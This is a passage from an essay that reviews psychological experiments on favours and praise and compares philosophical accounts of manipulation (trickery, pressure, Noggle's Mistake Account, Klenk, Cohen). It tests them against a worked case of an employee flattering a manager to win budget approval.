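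He first ran a pilot study with 96 students. Each student worked on a brainstorming task alongside a confederate, who secretly worked for him. The confederate went out for a drink and in most cases brought back a second one for the student. When the student said thank you, the confederate replied in one of three ways: "You're welcome", "Yep, you owe me one", or a reassurance that there was no need to pay anything back. On a seven-point scale, gratitude averaged about 4.5 among students who had received no drink and 6.6 among those who had. Obligation barely changed overall. A second confederate followed some of the students into the corridor and asked them informally how they felt. Of those who had received a drink, 88% said they felt thankful and 29% said they felt they owed the other person something. Among those who had heard "you owe me one", only 25% said they felt they owed something.

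The questionnaires also produced a result Goei had not predicted. People felt more obligated when the confederate mentioned repayment, even to say that none was necessary, than when the confederate said only "You're welcome" (4.65 and 4.36, against 3.27). The corridor interviews, which involved only a few people in each group, did not show the same pattern. But if the result is real, feeling indebted may depend on somebody drawing attention to the debt, as Dana does when she makes her request straight after her compliment.

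Goei designed the main experiment to make students likely to feel obligated. He told each of 160 students that they needed an examination booklet, which they didn't have. In the favour groups, a confederate either took a spare one out of a backpack or ran to a car about 200 yards away to get one and came back out of breath. Some students expected to work with the confederate again. After the session, the students filled in a questionnaire about their feelings. The confederate then stopped them outside and asked them to buy $1 raffle tickets for a school. Students who had received a booklet from the confederate agreed to buy an average of 1.25 tickets, compared with 0.68 for those who hadn't.

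Students who felt more grateful bought more tickets (the correlation, corrected for measurement error, was 0.30), but feeling obliged was almost unrelated to buying them (0.02). Students who felt obliged also tended to feel uncomfortable, as the pressure account would predict, but the discomfort did not lead them to buy tickets. The questionnaire also measured a mixture of selfish motives, including worry that people would think badly of anyone who failed to return the favour. Students scored low on this scale (2.9 out of 7), and their scores were unrelated to how many tickets they bought. So there was no sign that they bought tickets to protect their reputations, though the questions were about what people in general would think, not about the confederate's opinion.

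Goei and other researchers had found much the same in *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation* (2003), an experiment with 73 women. Receiving a favour made the women like the person who did it more and feel more obligated, but only liking affected whether they complied.

These results count against the idea that people return favours mainly to escape a debt, but they are less decisive than they look. In the main experiment, running to the car made students more grateful but did not make them buy more tickets. Gratitude was only correlated with buying tickets, and naturally generous people may both feel more grateful and buy more. The timing of the questionnaire matters even more for the pressure account, because students described their feelings after the favour but before the request, when they had nothing to refuse yet. If gratitude makes it painful to say no, they would have felt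 that pain later, when they were asked to buy tickets in the corridor, and nobody measured their feelings then.

In a master's thesis, *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*, Shaw (2008) tried to vary liking and obligation separately. Students arrived for an experiment and found a person shelving books, who told them the experiment had moved and walked them to the new room. On the way, this guide asked them to come back afterwards and help with the shelving. In the first study, with 60 students, the guide also bumped into someone outside the room. When the guide apologised kindly, 75% of the students came back to help, compared with 40% when the guide said nothing. After an insult, which should have made the guide less likeable, 50% came back, perhaps because some students found it funny.

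In the second study, also with 60 students, Shaw tried to vary how obliged the students felt. Some heard that showing people around had kept the guide from working all day, and others heard that the guide was glad of a break. In each group 70% came back, compared with 45% of those who heard neither remark. Shaw could not rule out that these differences were due to chance. Her pilot study also had not shown that the complaint about lost time made people feel more obliged, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of obligation.

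Her third study combined the remarks, with 44 students in four equal groups. When the guide complained about the lost time, six out of eleven students came back if he had apologised politely after the collision, and none did if he had been rude. When the guide had been glad of a break, four out of eleven came back whether he had been polite or rude. Shaw concludes that obligation has no effect on people who dislike their benefactor. With groups of eleven, two or three people behaving differently could have changed the result, but her suggestion is plausible. People may see an obligation to someone pleasant as a reason to help, but may only resent a rude person who complains about the trouble he has taken.

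Praise may not work the way any of these favours do. A soft drink quenches thirst whatever the giver's motive, and someone who ran to a car took some trouble to help. But Dana's compliment took her only a few seconds, and Omar knows that she exaggerated it.

### Experiments with praise

In a 2010 paper quoted in *Giving and Receiving Compliments* (2020), Grant, Fabrigar and Lim wrote that no strategy for securing compliance seems "more intuitively compelling" than compliments. They also called flattery "the infantry of negotiation". They were writing about praise, which is much closer to Dana's behaviour than a favour such as a free drink. But compliments might work because they make people feel indebted, make them like the person giving the compliment, or put them in a good mood.

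Cialdini, a leading researcher on persuasion, treats reciprocity and liking as separate principles and discusses compliments under liking. He cites research from the University of North Carolina in which false compliments made people like the speaker just as much as true ones did. His classification shows that he thinks praise works mainly through liking, but it doesn't settle whether praise also creates a sense of debt.

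The evidence that praise creates warmth is fairly strong. Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The size of the effects varied with the tactic, how transparent the ingratiation was, whether the person judging was the target or an onlooker, and whether the ingratiator was dealing with a superior, a subordinate or an equal. Eylon and Heyd cite the same article to support their view that completely transparent flattery fails to have its intended effect.

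Given the difference between liking and performance ratings, Dana can probably make Omar like her more easily than she can make him think better of her work. But the meta-analysis's two main outcomes don't measure how often people grant requests, such as approving a budget. It also covers many kinds of ingratiating behaviour, not only flattery.

Flattery can also create warmth when the recipient is somewhat suspicious of it. In the experiment in *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received comments from a face on a screen and recognised some of the praise as flattery. Compared with the control comments, the flattery still made them happier and made them like the face more, though sincere praise had a stronger effect on both. This supports the idea that Omar could warm to Dana in case C, though perhaps less than in case A, where he believes her. Vonk's explanation, that people want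 to believe good things about themselves, doesn't require a sense of debt.

There is some evidence that warmth makes people more willing to comply with large requests. In *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971), the psychologist Robert Baron influenced how much participants liked a person by varying how similar that person's attitudes seemed to their own and how favourably the person had apparently rated them. The favourable ratings were a kind of praise. Participants complied more often with someone they liked than with someone they disliked, but only when the request was relatively large. Because the study compared liked with disliked people, some of the difference may have come from reluctance to help a person who had been unfriendly. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of praise from the effect of shared opinions.

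Kirchler and Palan tested the effect of praise alone by weighing ice cream. Three men visited McDonald's restaurants in Innsbruck and Munich, five minutes apart, and each bought a vanilla cone from the same salesperson. One only ordered. Another added, "You have the best ice cream in town", and the third gave a tip, which averaged 13% of the price, before the salesperson filled the cone. The 36 salespeople served an average of 106 grams to the man who only ordered, 117 grams to the one who gave the compliment and 127 grams to the one who tipped. The compliment was better value than the tip once the researchers counted the tip's cost.

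They then bought durum doner, a wrap filled with roast meat, from sellers in 54 restaurants on up to five consecutive days. The wraps weighed about 422 grams on average. On the first day, customers who paid a compliment received only about 3 grams more than those who simply ordered, but by the fifth day the difference was more than 20 grams. Customers who tipped received about 17 grams more on both the first day and the last.

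This is good evidence that praise can bring material benefits. The researchers call the effect reciprocity, a word that covers both gratitude and a feeling of debt. Nobody had asked the sellers for a larger portion, so they could have served an ordinary one without refusing anything or feeling awkward, and the customer might never have noticed. The effect also grew over time, which seems to fit warmth better than debt. A seller who adds extra meat on Monday has arguably repaid Monday's compliment, but his liking for a friendly regular can build up over the week.

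Kirchler and Palan mention other possible motives. A customer who praises the food may seem to want more of it, and a kind seller may respond with a larger portion. Sellers may also feel guilty if they fall short of what the customer expects. That guilt is close to the fear of losing someone's good opinion. A seller whose customer calls his doner the best in town every lunchtime has a reputation to keep up, and a small portion would damage it. If that was the sellers' motive, the praise did put some pressure on them by giving them a standard to meet. We cannot tell from the weights of the wraps which motive the sellers had.

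An experiment at Leiden University came out differently. According to Leiden Psychology Blog's *Need help?*, participants solved a Sudoku puzzle and then received a compliment on their performance, one on their appearance, or none. The experimenter then dropped some pens, seemingly by accident, and counted how many the participant picked up. People complimented on their performance picked up fewer than those who received no compliment, and people complimented on their appearance came in between. But those who received compliments liked the experimenter more.

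The researcher, who had expected compliments to increase help, describes the findings as preliminary and reports no figures, so they are weak evidence. They do show that liking someone doesn't always lead to helping them. Dropped pens are a reasonable test of small kindnesses. Fox, Araujo and colleagues (2015), in *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks*, found that people were more likely to pick up pens for someone who had made an effort to hold a door for them than for someone who had held it effortlessly. A favour that takes effort may therefore prompt help that an effortless compliment does not.

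The Leiden compliments may also have failed because the experimenter never asked for help, so participants did not have to refuse. If praise works by making refusal uncomfortable, it should do nothing when there is no request, which is roughly what happened. But the sellers in Austria and Germany gave more food without being asked to, so this explanation does not fit both studies. It also does not explain why compliments on performance seemed to reduce help rather than have no effect.

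### Does warmth push or pull?

Even if flattery works mainly through warmth, warmth may not be a form of pressure. People who like each other want to help each other, and they feel bad when they can't. This is a normal part of friendship, and people don't usually think of it as a penalty that friends impose. Eylon and Heyd themselves say that honest compliments rightly give pleasure and can lead to valuable relationships. If Omar approves the budget because he likes Dana and is happy to help her, her praise seems to have made him want to say yes. Someone who gives in to nagging, by contrast, only wants it to stop.

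The objection applies less well to the other two motives, because a sense of debt is unpleasant in itself, and so is the thought that someone is about to think less of you. But the evidence for these motives is weaker. Goei found that feelings of obligation did not predict what people did for someone who had done them a favour, and none of the experiments with praise measured obligation directly.

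A defender of the pressure account can reply that it matters why refusing is hard. A carpet seller who makes tea for his customers, asks about their children and spends an hour unrolling rugs may be a delightful man. He may also know that many people will then find it hard to leave without buying anything. If he makes the tea for that reason, he is making it unpleasant to refuse in order to sell carpets, and the kindness of the gesture makes little difference. A friend's affection may make it just as hard to say no, but the friend did not become fond of someone for that purpose. On this view, Dana puts pressure on Omar if she praises him so that he will feel bad about refusing.

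The reply is right that a pleasant act can be a way of applying pressure, but Dana's purpose alone doesn't make refusing unpleasant for Omar. Suppose she plans the whole conversation to make him fond of her, and it works so well that he is delighted to help. She has pressured him only if he agrees at least partly to avoid the unpleasantness of refusing, and here he doesn't. Her plan may still be wrong, and it might be manipulative for a different reason.

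One way to tell is to imagine that Omar has an easy way out. Suppose Dana's phone rings just after she makes her request, and she has to leave before he can answer. If the warmth attracts him, he will still want to approve the budget when he gets back to his desk. If he was only reluctant to disappoint her in person, he will be relieved and may never mention the budget again.

Several of the experiments gave people an easy way out, and liking often had an effect anyway, which pressure from a disappointed flatterer can hardly explain. Shaw's guide told the students that they need not answer straight away, so anyone who didn't want to shelve books could stay away. In her first study, a kind apology to a third person still brought more of them back. The doner sellers could have served normal portions. Nobody was waiting for the readers of Chan and Sengupta's department-store leaflet to answer,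 and the leaflet had its strongest effect on coupon choices three days later.

On the other hand, there is good reason to think that facing the other person matters. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments on why people find it harder to refuse a request in person. It concludes that people comply because they are concerned about how the requester's face will react. The effect was weaker when the requester had an inexpressive face or when the person deciding was not very sensitive to faces. Omar is in a similar situation in case C, where he can see Dana waiting and imagine her smile disappearing. However, the research was about requests in general, not requests that follow praise.

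Praise could make that moment worse. Omar might find it harder to watch Dana's face fall after a friendly conversation than after a curt email, even if he discounts everything she said about his talk. But the studies of praise did not measure how unpleasant people expected a refusal to be, and the study of faces did not vary whether the requester had paid a compliment. A direct test would give some people praise before a request and others none, then have some in each group answer in person and let the rest answer later in private. If praise increased agreement only among those who had to answer in person, that would be strong evidence of pressure. If it had the same effect in private, most of its influence would have to come from something else, such as liking for the person who gave it.

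## Can one account of manipulation cover both sides of flattery?

Suppose Omar approves Dana's budget both in case A, where he believes her praise, and in case C, where he sees through it but finds it awkward to refuse. Many people would say she manipulated him both times. An account based only on false beliefs leaves out case C, while one based only on pressure leaves out case A, at least if Omar is so pleased that he has no wish to refuse. Philosophers who want to cover both cases have tried joining the two ideas with "or", joining them with "and", and looking for something they have in common.

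### Either trickery or pressure

The simplest solution is to say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow took roughly this approach in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with the idea that a manipulator might use deception, pressure, or a supposed weakness of the other person. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the other person unable to resist. His final definition mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

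Vanity is an obvious weakness of this kind, so flattery seems to fit the definition well. Case A fits in two ways, because Dana lies to Omar and also counts on his wanting to hear that his talk was good. Case C fits less well. Omar's vanity hasn't made him believe anything, and he gives way because he dislikes disappointing people to their faces. It isn't clear that this is a weakness, since a manager who didn't mind it at all would be unpleasant to work for. Omar is also able to resist, since he could say no and put up with a moment of discomfort.

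The word "supposed" helps a little, because Dana need only think that Omar has a weakness. But whether she is manipulating him then depends on her opinion of him. If she has noticed that he can never say no to anyone who has been nice to him, she is manipulating him. If she praises everybody before asking for things and has never thought about Omar's character, she may not be, though refusing is just as awkward for him. She might still be attempting to manipulate him through deception, which is enough because Rudinow was defining attempts. If she hoped that Omar would believe her praise, she attempted to deceive him, but the attempt failed and she got her budget through pressure she hadn't planned.

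As the Encyclopedia points out, a definition with an "or" in it also doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things. Klenk adds in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that nobody has yet given a proper analysis of pressure. There may be nothing to explain, since "jade" turned out to name two different minerals and jewellers still use the word. But with flattery, the two kinds of manipulation would be oddly close. Dana could use the same words, have the same motive and make the same request in both cases. Whether she had tricked Omar or pressured him would depend on how well he judged his own talk.

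### Both at once

Patricia Greenspan (2003) suggested that manipulation seems to have "a foot in both" coercion and deception, and so fits neither category squarely. A lot of ordinary flattery is like this. Suppose Omar suspects that Dana is exaggerating but doesn't realise that she thought the talk was bad. He believes that she admires him, and the risk of losing her admiration makes it harder for him to refuse. His false belief therefore creates some of the pressure. Flattery of this kind lies between cases A and C, and may well be more common than either.

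If Greenspan's remark is a definition, though, it is too strict. The Encyclopedia objects that there seem to be cases of pure peer pressure, with no false beliefs, and of pure misdirection, with no pressure. Flattery can be an example of either. Omar has no false belief in case C. Case A need not involve pressure, since Dana could email her request a week after praising the talk, and Omar could decline in one line. If manipulation required both deception and pressure, neither case would count. Greenspan may not have meant the remark as a definition, however. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, complains that such remarks are too vague to show which combinations of these elements amount to manipulation.

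Sapir Handelman suggests a looser account, in which deception and pressure are matters of degree. Case A would then be close to plain lying, and case C would be a small step toward coercion. But the amount of pressure is a poor guide to how coercive flattery is, because praise from the right person can be very hard to resist without being any closer to coercion. Cohen imagines a girl telling a teenage boy who is infatuated with her that she will think he is really cool if he does something. This may move him more than the threat of arrest would, but only the threat is coercive.

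Greenspan is more helpful on who flatters whom. She notes that people often recommend manipulation to those who cannot pursue their aims openly, particularly women and others in subordinate positions. Dana is in that position because she can't approve her own budget. Greenspan also suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of a particular relationship. If so, a compliment that would be harmless from Omar's wife when she wants to choose the restaurant could be wrong from an employee who wants the department's money. This helps explain how bad an act of flattery is, but not what makes it manipulation.

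### Noggle's Mistake Account

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) tries to extend his earlier trickery account to pressure by arguing that manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery clearly involves a mistake, since it leads a person into a faulty mental state. It is harder to show that people who give in to pressure are also making one.

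Suppose Omar thinks Dana's budget is £5,000 too high. Dana could still make it sensible for him to approve it. She could offer to take on work that would otherwise cost the department £8,000, which would make approval a good bargain. She could also threaten to delete the department's files, which would be coercion but would make approval the lesser evil. In both cases, Omar would be choosing the best option he had left.

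In case C, Dana adds only a minute of embarrassment. Omar doesn't think avoiding that is worth £5,000, so if he acts on his own view he will refuse. If he approves the budget, he does something he considers worse than refusing. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. A more familiar example is someone who decides it would be best to get up and then stays in bed.

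As Cohen sets out the argument, Noggle thinks manipulative pressure differs from bargaining and coercion because the incentive isn't big enough to make compliance the right choice. The pressure therefore succeeds only if the other person overreacts to the incentive. On this view, trickery and pressure both get a person to make a mistake. With trickery the mistake is adopting a faulty mental state, and with pressure it is making an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgment.

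Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025), a book-length defence of the account, lists flattery as ordinary manipulation, along with nagging, emotional blackmail and charm offensives. One mechanism it discusses is the tendency to choose a lesser good over a greater one when the lesser good is immediately available. In Case C, for example, Omar feels relief as soon as he says yes, and the missing £5,000 may not trouble him until the end of the year.

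The account gives a plausible verdict on case A, where Omar approves the budget partly because he wrongly believes that Dana admires his talk. It also explains why flattery can belong on both sides. A flatterer wants a decision that the other person wouldn't make if he were thinking clearly, and she may not care whether she gets it by confusing him or by embarrassing him.

In his 1996 paper, Noggle judged the other person's mental states by the standards that the manipulator accepts for that person. This creates a difficulty, because Dana presumably thinks her budget is reasonable. If so, she isn't trying to make Omar choose something she considers worse. Noggle could reply that akrasia depends on Omar's judgement, not on hers. She is still getting him to act against what he thinks best, which is a lapse even if her budget is sound. The reply seems right, but it means using Dana's standards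 for trickery and Omar's for akrasia, so the two sides of the account are less alike than they first appear.

### Is Omar acting against his better judgement?

Whether case C involves akrasia depends on what Omar is thinking when he says yes. If he is thinking "I shouldn't be doing this", Noggle's description fits him exactly. But he may have warmed to Dana, and then her disappointment may matter enough to him that approving the budget seems best. In that case his judgement has changed, so he isn't acting against it.

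Noggle can still say that this Omar has made a mistake, but of the kind that belongs with trickery. If Dana's pleasure deserves little or no weight in a decision about the department's money, a desire to please her that settles the decision is faulty. Noggle dealt in the same way with Hansel, whose sulking leads Gretel to give his wishes too much weight. The Mistake Account can therefore still apply if Omar isn't akratic, but applying it then requires a view about how much a manager should care about pleasing his staff, and people who agree about everything else may disagree about that.

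The account has more trouble with a case in which Omar makes no mistake. Suppose the disputed sum is only £200. Omar may decide, perhaps rightly, that it isn't worth an unpleasant conversation with someone he works with every day. Yet Dana may have arranged the whole scene so that he would decide this. If manipulation is the attempt to cause a mistake, she seems to have been shrewd but not manipulative.

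The experiments on praise and favours can't show how often each of these things happens. To find akrasia, a researcher would have to record what people thought best just before they gave in. Asking them afterwards wouldn't be enough, because someone who has just agreed to a bad budget has a motive to find merits in it.

### Cohen's objections

Cohen calls Noggle's proposal the only serious attempt at a unifying theory, but argues that people can give in to manipulative pressure without making a mistake. He borrows an example from Barnhill in which your partner wants to go on a family camping trip and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. Your partner has pressured you, but you understand what is happening and correctly decide that going is better than disappointing the children.

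A flatterer could do the same thing. Dana could wait for a team meeting, praise Omar as a manager who always backs his people, and then bring up her budget. Refusing in front of everyone might damage the team's morale, so approving might really be best. Noggle could say that she has changed Omar's situation without interfering with his mind, and his 1996 paper did set such cases aside. Cohen thinks this restriction goes against ordinary usage and that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of influence. The two do blend in the meeting, where Dana uses the same praise to influence both Omar's feelings and his colleagues' expectations.

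In another of Cohen's examples, someone is dithering between two options and will obviously choose the better one. A friend, worried that it may soon be too late, nags and rushes him until he shouts that he will take the better one. The friend has pressured him, but only into the choice he would have made anyway. Similarly, Omar might approve Dana's budget every year after two weeks of hesitation, and she might praise his talk only to get his signature sooner.

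Cohen also denies that the strength of an incentive determines whether it is manipulative. He says that offers of money and sex might tempt someone equally, but in many situations only the offer of sex would seem manipulative. The same is probably true of praise. If Dana offered to cover one of Omar's shifts in return for his approval, the offer might influence him exactly as much as her compliments do. It might be improper, but it would be strange to call it manipulative.

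Cohen's most general objection is that it can be a virtue to let other people sway you. People live under constant social pressure, and a well-adjusted person sometimes gives way even when the pressure doesn't strictly justify it, because he doubts his own judgement or trusts that others have noticed something he hasn't. Cohen suggests that giving way for these reasons may not always be a mistake.

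These objections show that a person can respond sensibly to pressure that looks manipulative. They are weaker against Noggle's view of everyday flattery. When Dana praises Omar in private, he loses very little by refusing, and anyone who gives up £5,000 to avoid that small loss has probably made a mistake. A readiness to be swayed is also more attractive in someone choosing a film with friends than in someone responsible for other people's money.

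The Encyclopedia mentions a further worry, that calling manipulation a mistake may not fully capture how it feels. If Omar had overrated his talk on his own, he would feel foolish when he found out. If he discovered that Dana had encouraged him to overrate it so that he would sign her budget, he would also feel used. The mistake would be the same in both cases, so something else must account for the difference. Noggle and Cohen have continued the argument in a special issue on manipulation. The Journal of Practical Ethics' *new content alert* lists a paper by each in that issue and a reply from each to the other.

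### What the flatterer doesn't care about

If Omar's state of mind is so hard to pin down, it may be better to look for the common element in Dana's. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, a manipulator chooses a way to influence someone without caring whether it will show that person any reasons to do what she wants. Dana chose praise because it works. She knows that the quality of Omar's talk gives him no reason to approve her budget, and she doesn't care.

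That is equally true in both cases, so Klenk can call Dana a manipulator in each without knowing whether Omar believed her, felt embarrassed or merely warmed to her. Klenk also seems to describe her aims more accurately than Noggle does. His *Interpersonal Manipulation* discusses a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will take the healthy items. The manager wants them to eat well, and if they choose for poor reasons, that is at most a side effect. Similarly, Dana wants her budget approved. She isn't trying to cause a mistake, and she would be just as happy if Omar approved it after studying the figures.

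Klenk developed this account in reply to the popular view that manipulation is hidden influence. Case C counts against that view, since Omar can see what Dana is doing. But Klenk thinks the view's critics have overlooked that it helps to distinguish manipulation from coercion. Suppose Omar sees what Dana is doing and still approves the budget. If he does so willingly, it isn't obvious what she has done wrong, and if he does so unwillingly, she seems to have coerced him. Klenk answers that manipulation can be open and still differ from coercion, because it is defined by the manipulator's carelessness about reasons.

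Klenk calls the flatterer "careless" only in the sense that she doesn't care about reasons. She may still choose her words and her moment with great care. But a lot of innocent kindness is careless in the same sense, which is a problem for Klenk's account. Cohen gives the example of a friendly pat on the shoulder that encourages a colleague at a difficult moment. He uses it against a different theory, but it seems to be a problem for Klenk as well. Similarly, someone who tells a nervous speaker that he looks very distinguished is trying to calm him down, and probably hasn't asked herself whether his appearance gives him any reason to be calm. Klenk could say that her remark does reveal a reason, because it shows the speaker that he has a friend in the room. If so, Dana's compliment may show Omar something similar.

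Marcia Baron also starts from the influencer's state of mind, but treats manipulativeness as a vice, that of trying to influence people too much, or in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. At the opposite extreme is the person who won't interfere even to stop a drunken guest from driving home. Baron's view resembles Aristotle's view of the flatterer, and Dana could show the vice in either case. Baron adds that a manipulator may be merely reckless about how she gets her way, and may not be aware of it, which fits people who flatter out of habit. But as the Encyclopedia notes, coercing people is also a way of influencing them too much, and so is pestering them with good arguments they have asked not to hear. Baron's account would therefore need something more to explain why flattery is manipulative when such pestering is only tiresome.

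### More or less manipulative

In *Manipulation*, a later chapter of his book, Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition will succeed. He treats manipulation as a "cluster concept", meaning that a number of features count towards it and none is necessary. He lists ten. They include the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention, whether she gets into the other person's head, whether she exploits a psychological vulnerability, and whether she bypasses or subverts his rational control. The rest are a lack of openness, the effect on the other person, whether she acts for her own sake, whether she makes him a pawn in some grand plan, and how little one would expect such influence in that setting. The more of these features an act has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

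Case A has most of them. Dana has worked out what Omar would like to hear, she exploits his hope that the talk went well, she hides her purpose, and she acts for her own benefit. The case scores low on only a couple, because one budget request is not a grand plan and people expect compliments after a talk. Case C has fewer, because Omar can see what she is doing and his judgement of the talk is unaffected. So case A is the more manipulative of the two, which seems right, and the comparison doesn't require deciding whether case C counts as manipulation. Decius's flattery of Caesar would score highly on nearly all of them.

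This approach also separates flattery from some other lies. In Cohen's example, Smith is in a bad mood and tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market, to avoid a conversation. Smith deceives the stranger but takes no interest in how the stranger's mind works and isn't trying to use him. Noggle treats all deception as manipulation, so he would have to include this case, but Cohen doesn't. Suppose Dana is late for a train when Omar stops her in the corridor to ask about his talk, and she says "Superb!" and keeps walking. She tells him much the same lie as in case A, but she does it to get away from him, which on Cohen's view makes it much less like manipulation.

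Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that what unites the features is how people see the act. They call it manipulative when it strikes them as one person operating another like a machine. Ordinary persuasion mixes arguments with tone, timing and charm, and as these gradually change, observers at some point begin to see it this way. If Dana praises the talk, chats for a while and explains why she needs the money, an onlooker may notice nothing wrong. If she uses the same words of praise before every request she makes, the onlooker will soon start to see her as pressing buttons.

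Because the features come in degrees, Cohen finds manipulation everywhere, much of it harmless. In his example of an ordinary morning, a parent gets a small daughter to change out of her pyjamas by telling her that dressing quickly will show she is truly a grown-up. The parent then gives a bad-tempered landlord a big smile and a cheerful greeting to stay on good terms with him. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen 2025) argues that manipulation is often essential to politeness, and so to treating people with respect. The publisher's description calls manipulation a "lubricant" of social frictions. A compliment that settles someone's nerves before a difficult conversation would be a good example.

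The Encyclopedia replies that people usually mean to criticise something when they call it manipulation. If a smile for the landlord counts, then telling Dana that she has manipulated Omar is hardly an accusation, and we still need to explain why flattering a child into getting dressed is fine and flattering a manager out of £5,000 isn't. The cluster account has another drawback for anyone who wants a verdict. Cohen relies on perception to judge which combinations of features amount to manipulation, so two people could agree about everything that Dana and Omar said and thought, yet disagree about whether case C was manipulation or only an awkward conversation.

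### Facts, words and values

The table applies each account to the two cases.

| Manipulation as... | Case A (Omar believes the praise) | Case C (Omar sees through it) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, or playing on a supposed weakness | Yes | Yes, if Dana hoped to deceive him or aimed at a weakness |
| Deception and pressure together | Only if refusing was also awkward | No |
| Getting someone to make a mistake | Yes | Yes, if he was akratic or gave her wishes too much weight |
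| Not caring whether the influence reveals reasons | Yes | Yes |
| The vice of excessive influence | Yes, if this was a wrong way to influence him | Yes, on the same condition |
| A cluster of features | Strongly | More weakly |

Several of the conditions in the table are matters of fact, such as whether Dana hoped that Omar would believe her, and whether Omar thought he was making the wrong decision when he said yes. These facts are hard to find out, but they don't depend on what anyone means by "manipulation". The dispute over whether pressure usually works through akrasia is also mainly factual, and so far neither side has much evidence.

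Other disagreements are about the concept of manipulation, and would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Suppose we know that Omar sensibly gave up £200 to avoid an unpleasant conversation, and that Dana had counted on his doing so. On the Mistake Account she has not manipulated him, but on Cohen's account she may well have. Similarly, the parent's remark to the child in pyjamas is either harmless manipulation or not manipulation, depending on whether the word "manipulation" has to express disapproval.

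How much Omar ought to care about disappointing Dana is a question of value, so knowing the facts and agreeing on what "manipulation" means would not answer it. Noggle needs an answer to say whether Omar's wish to please Dana is a mistake, and Baron needs one to say whether she has gone too far.

According to the Encyclopedia, Barnhill has more recently argued that in many practical disputes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. In case A, that feature is Dana's lie to Omar about his talk. In case C, it is that she made an honest refusal harder than it needed to be, and Omar can object to that whether or not he calls it manipulation.

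## Is sincere praise manipulative when it is given to get something?

In case B, Omar's talk was good, and Dana tells him so without exaggerating. She then asks him to approve her budget. If she had wanted nothing from him, she wouldn't have praised the talk. Unlike in case A, Omar can't accuse her of lying. If he likes her and is happy to help, he also can't complain that she made it awkward to refuse, as he could in case C. But he might still feel slightly cheated if he found out why she praised him, though it isn't obvious what she would have cheated him of.

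### What the compliment tells Omar

Eylon and Heyd would say that he learns nothing from her compliment, because she might also have praised a bad talk if that had been useful. They think this holds even if she is a good judge of talks and has a reputation for reliability.

Suppose that 30% of the talks at Omar's company are good. An honest judge praises 80% of the good talks and mistakenly praises 10% of the bad ones. A flatterer praises 95% of the good talks and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 talks, the honest judge praises 240 good ones and 70 bad ones, so a talk she praises has a 240 in 310 chance of being good, or about 77%. The flatterer praises 285 good talks and 630 bad ones, so a talk she praises has a 285 in 915 chance, or about 31%. Omar could have guessed 30% without hearing the flatterer's praise, so he learns almost nothing from it. This is true even though his talk was good,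 because she would probably have praised it even if it had been bad.

But not everyone who praises for gain is like this. Suppose Dana is as good a judge as the honest one and never praises a talk she thinks is bad. The only difference is that she praises speakers only when she wants a favour from them, and she wants one from one speaker in ten, whatever the quality of the talk. She then praises 24 good talks and, through honest mistakes, 7 bad ones. The chance that a talk she praises was good is 24 out of 31, again 77%. The table, which uses the same invented figures, also shows what Omar can conclude if a speaker says nothing.

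| Speaker | Good talks praised (of 300) | Bad talks praised (of 700) | Chance a praised talk was good | Chance an unpraised talk was good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judge | 240 | 70 | 77% | 9% |
| Flatterer | 285 | 630 | 31% | 18% |
| Honest judge who speaks only when she wants a favour | 24 | 7 | 77% | 28% |

Praise is informative to the extent that the speaker praises good work more often than bad. The honest judge praises good work eight times as often as bad work, while the flatterer praises it only slightly more often. Wanting a favour makes Dana speak less often, but it doesn't change her ratio. Eylon and Heyd's argument combines two claims about the flatterer: she would have kept quiet if she had nothing to gain, and she would have praised bad work if doing so had been useful. Only the second makes her praise uninformative. Case B includes the first claim but doesn't specify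 whether the second is true.

Eylon and Heyd could reply that a speaker like this is rare, because people who want something tend to persuade themselves that their praise is true. They point out that even cynical flatterers often deceive themselves about what they are doing. Suppose that wanting a favour makes Dana lenient, so that she sincerely admires 90% of the good talks and 40% of the bad ones. The chance that a talk she praises was good then falls to 49%, though she never says anything she doesn't believe. This danger seems real, and it gives Omar a reason to discount sincere praise a little when it comes from people who need his signature, but it doesn't show that the praise is worthless.

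If Dana speaks only when she wants a favour, Omar does lose the information in her silence. He can be fairly sure that his talk was bad when the honest judge says nothing, but he learns almost nothing from Dana's silence because she is usually silent. If all his colleagues behaved as she does, he would hear about his good talks mainly from people with requests, and he could hardly ever infer from silence that a talk was bad. Diken, Akcali and Tuzun (2025), in *Flattery and the Misanthrope*, find a related idea in Plato's *Gorgias*. Besides the familiar sense of flattery as untruth, they identify a second sense, in which people distort ideas and practices by using them as instruments. Dana's habit does a little damage of this kind to the practice of paying compliments. However, it hardly harms Omar on this occasion, since he knows more about his talk than if she had said nothing.

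A sincere compliment can also mislead by being selective. To test theories of manipulation, Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* uses the example of a medical researcher who tells terminally ill patients that a new drug extends life for twice as long as their present one. This is true, and he also warns them that the new drug often has serious side effects, but he doesn't mention that "twice as long" means two months instead of one. Dana could similarly praise Omar's excellent delivery so that he won't wonder about his figures, which were wrong. Her praise would be sincere, but it would leave him with a false idea of how the talk had gone.

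### Hiding the motive

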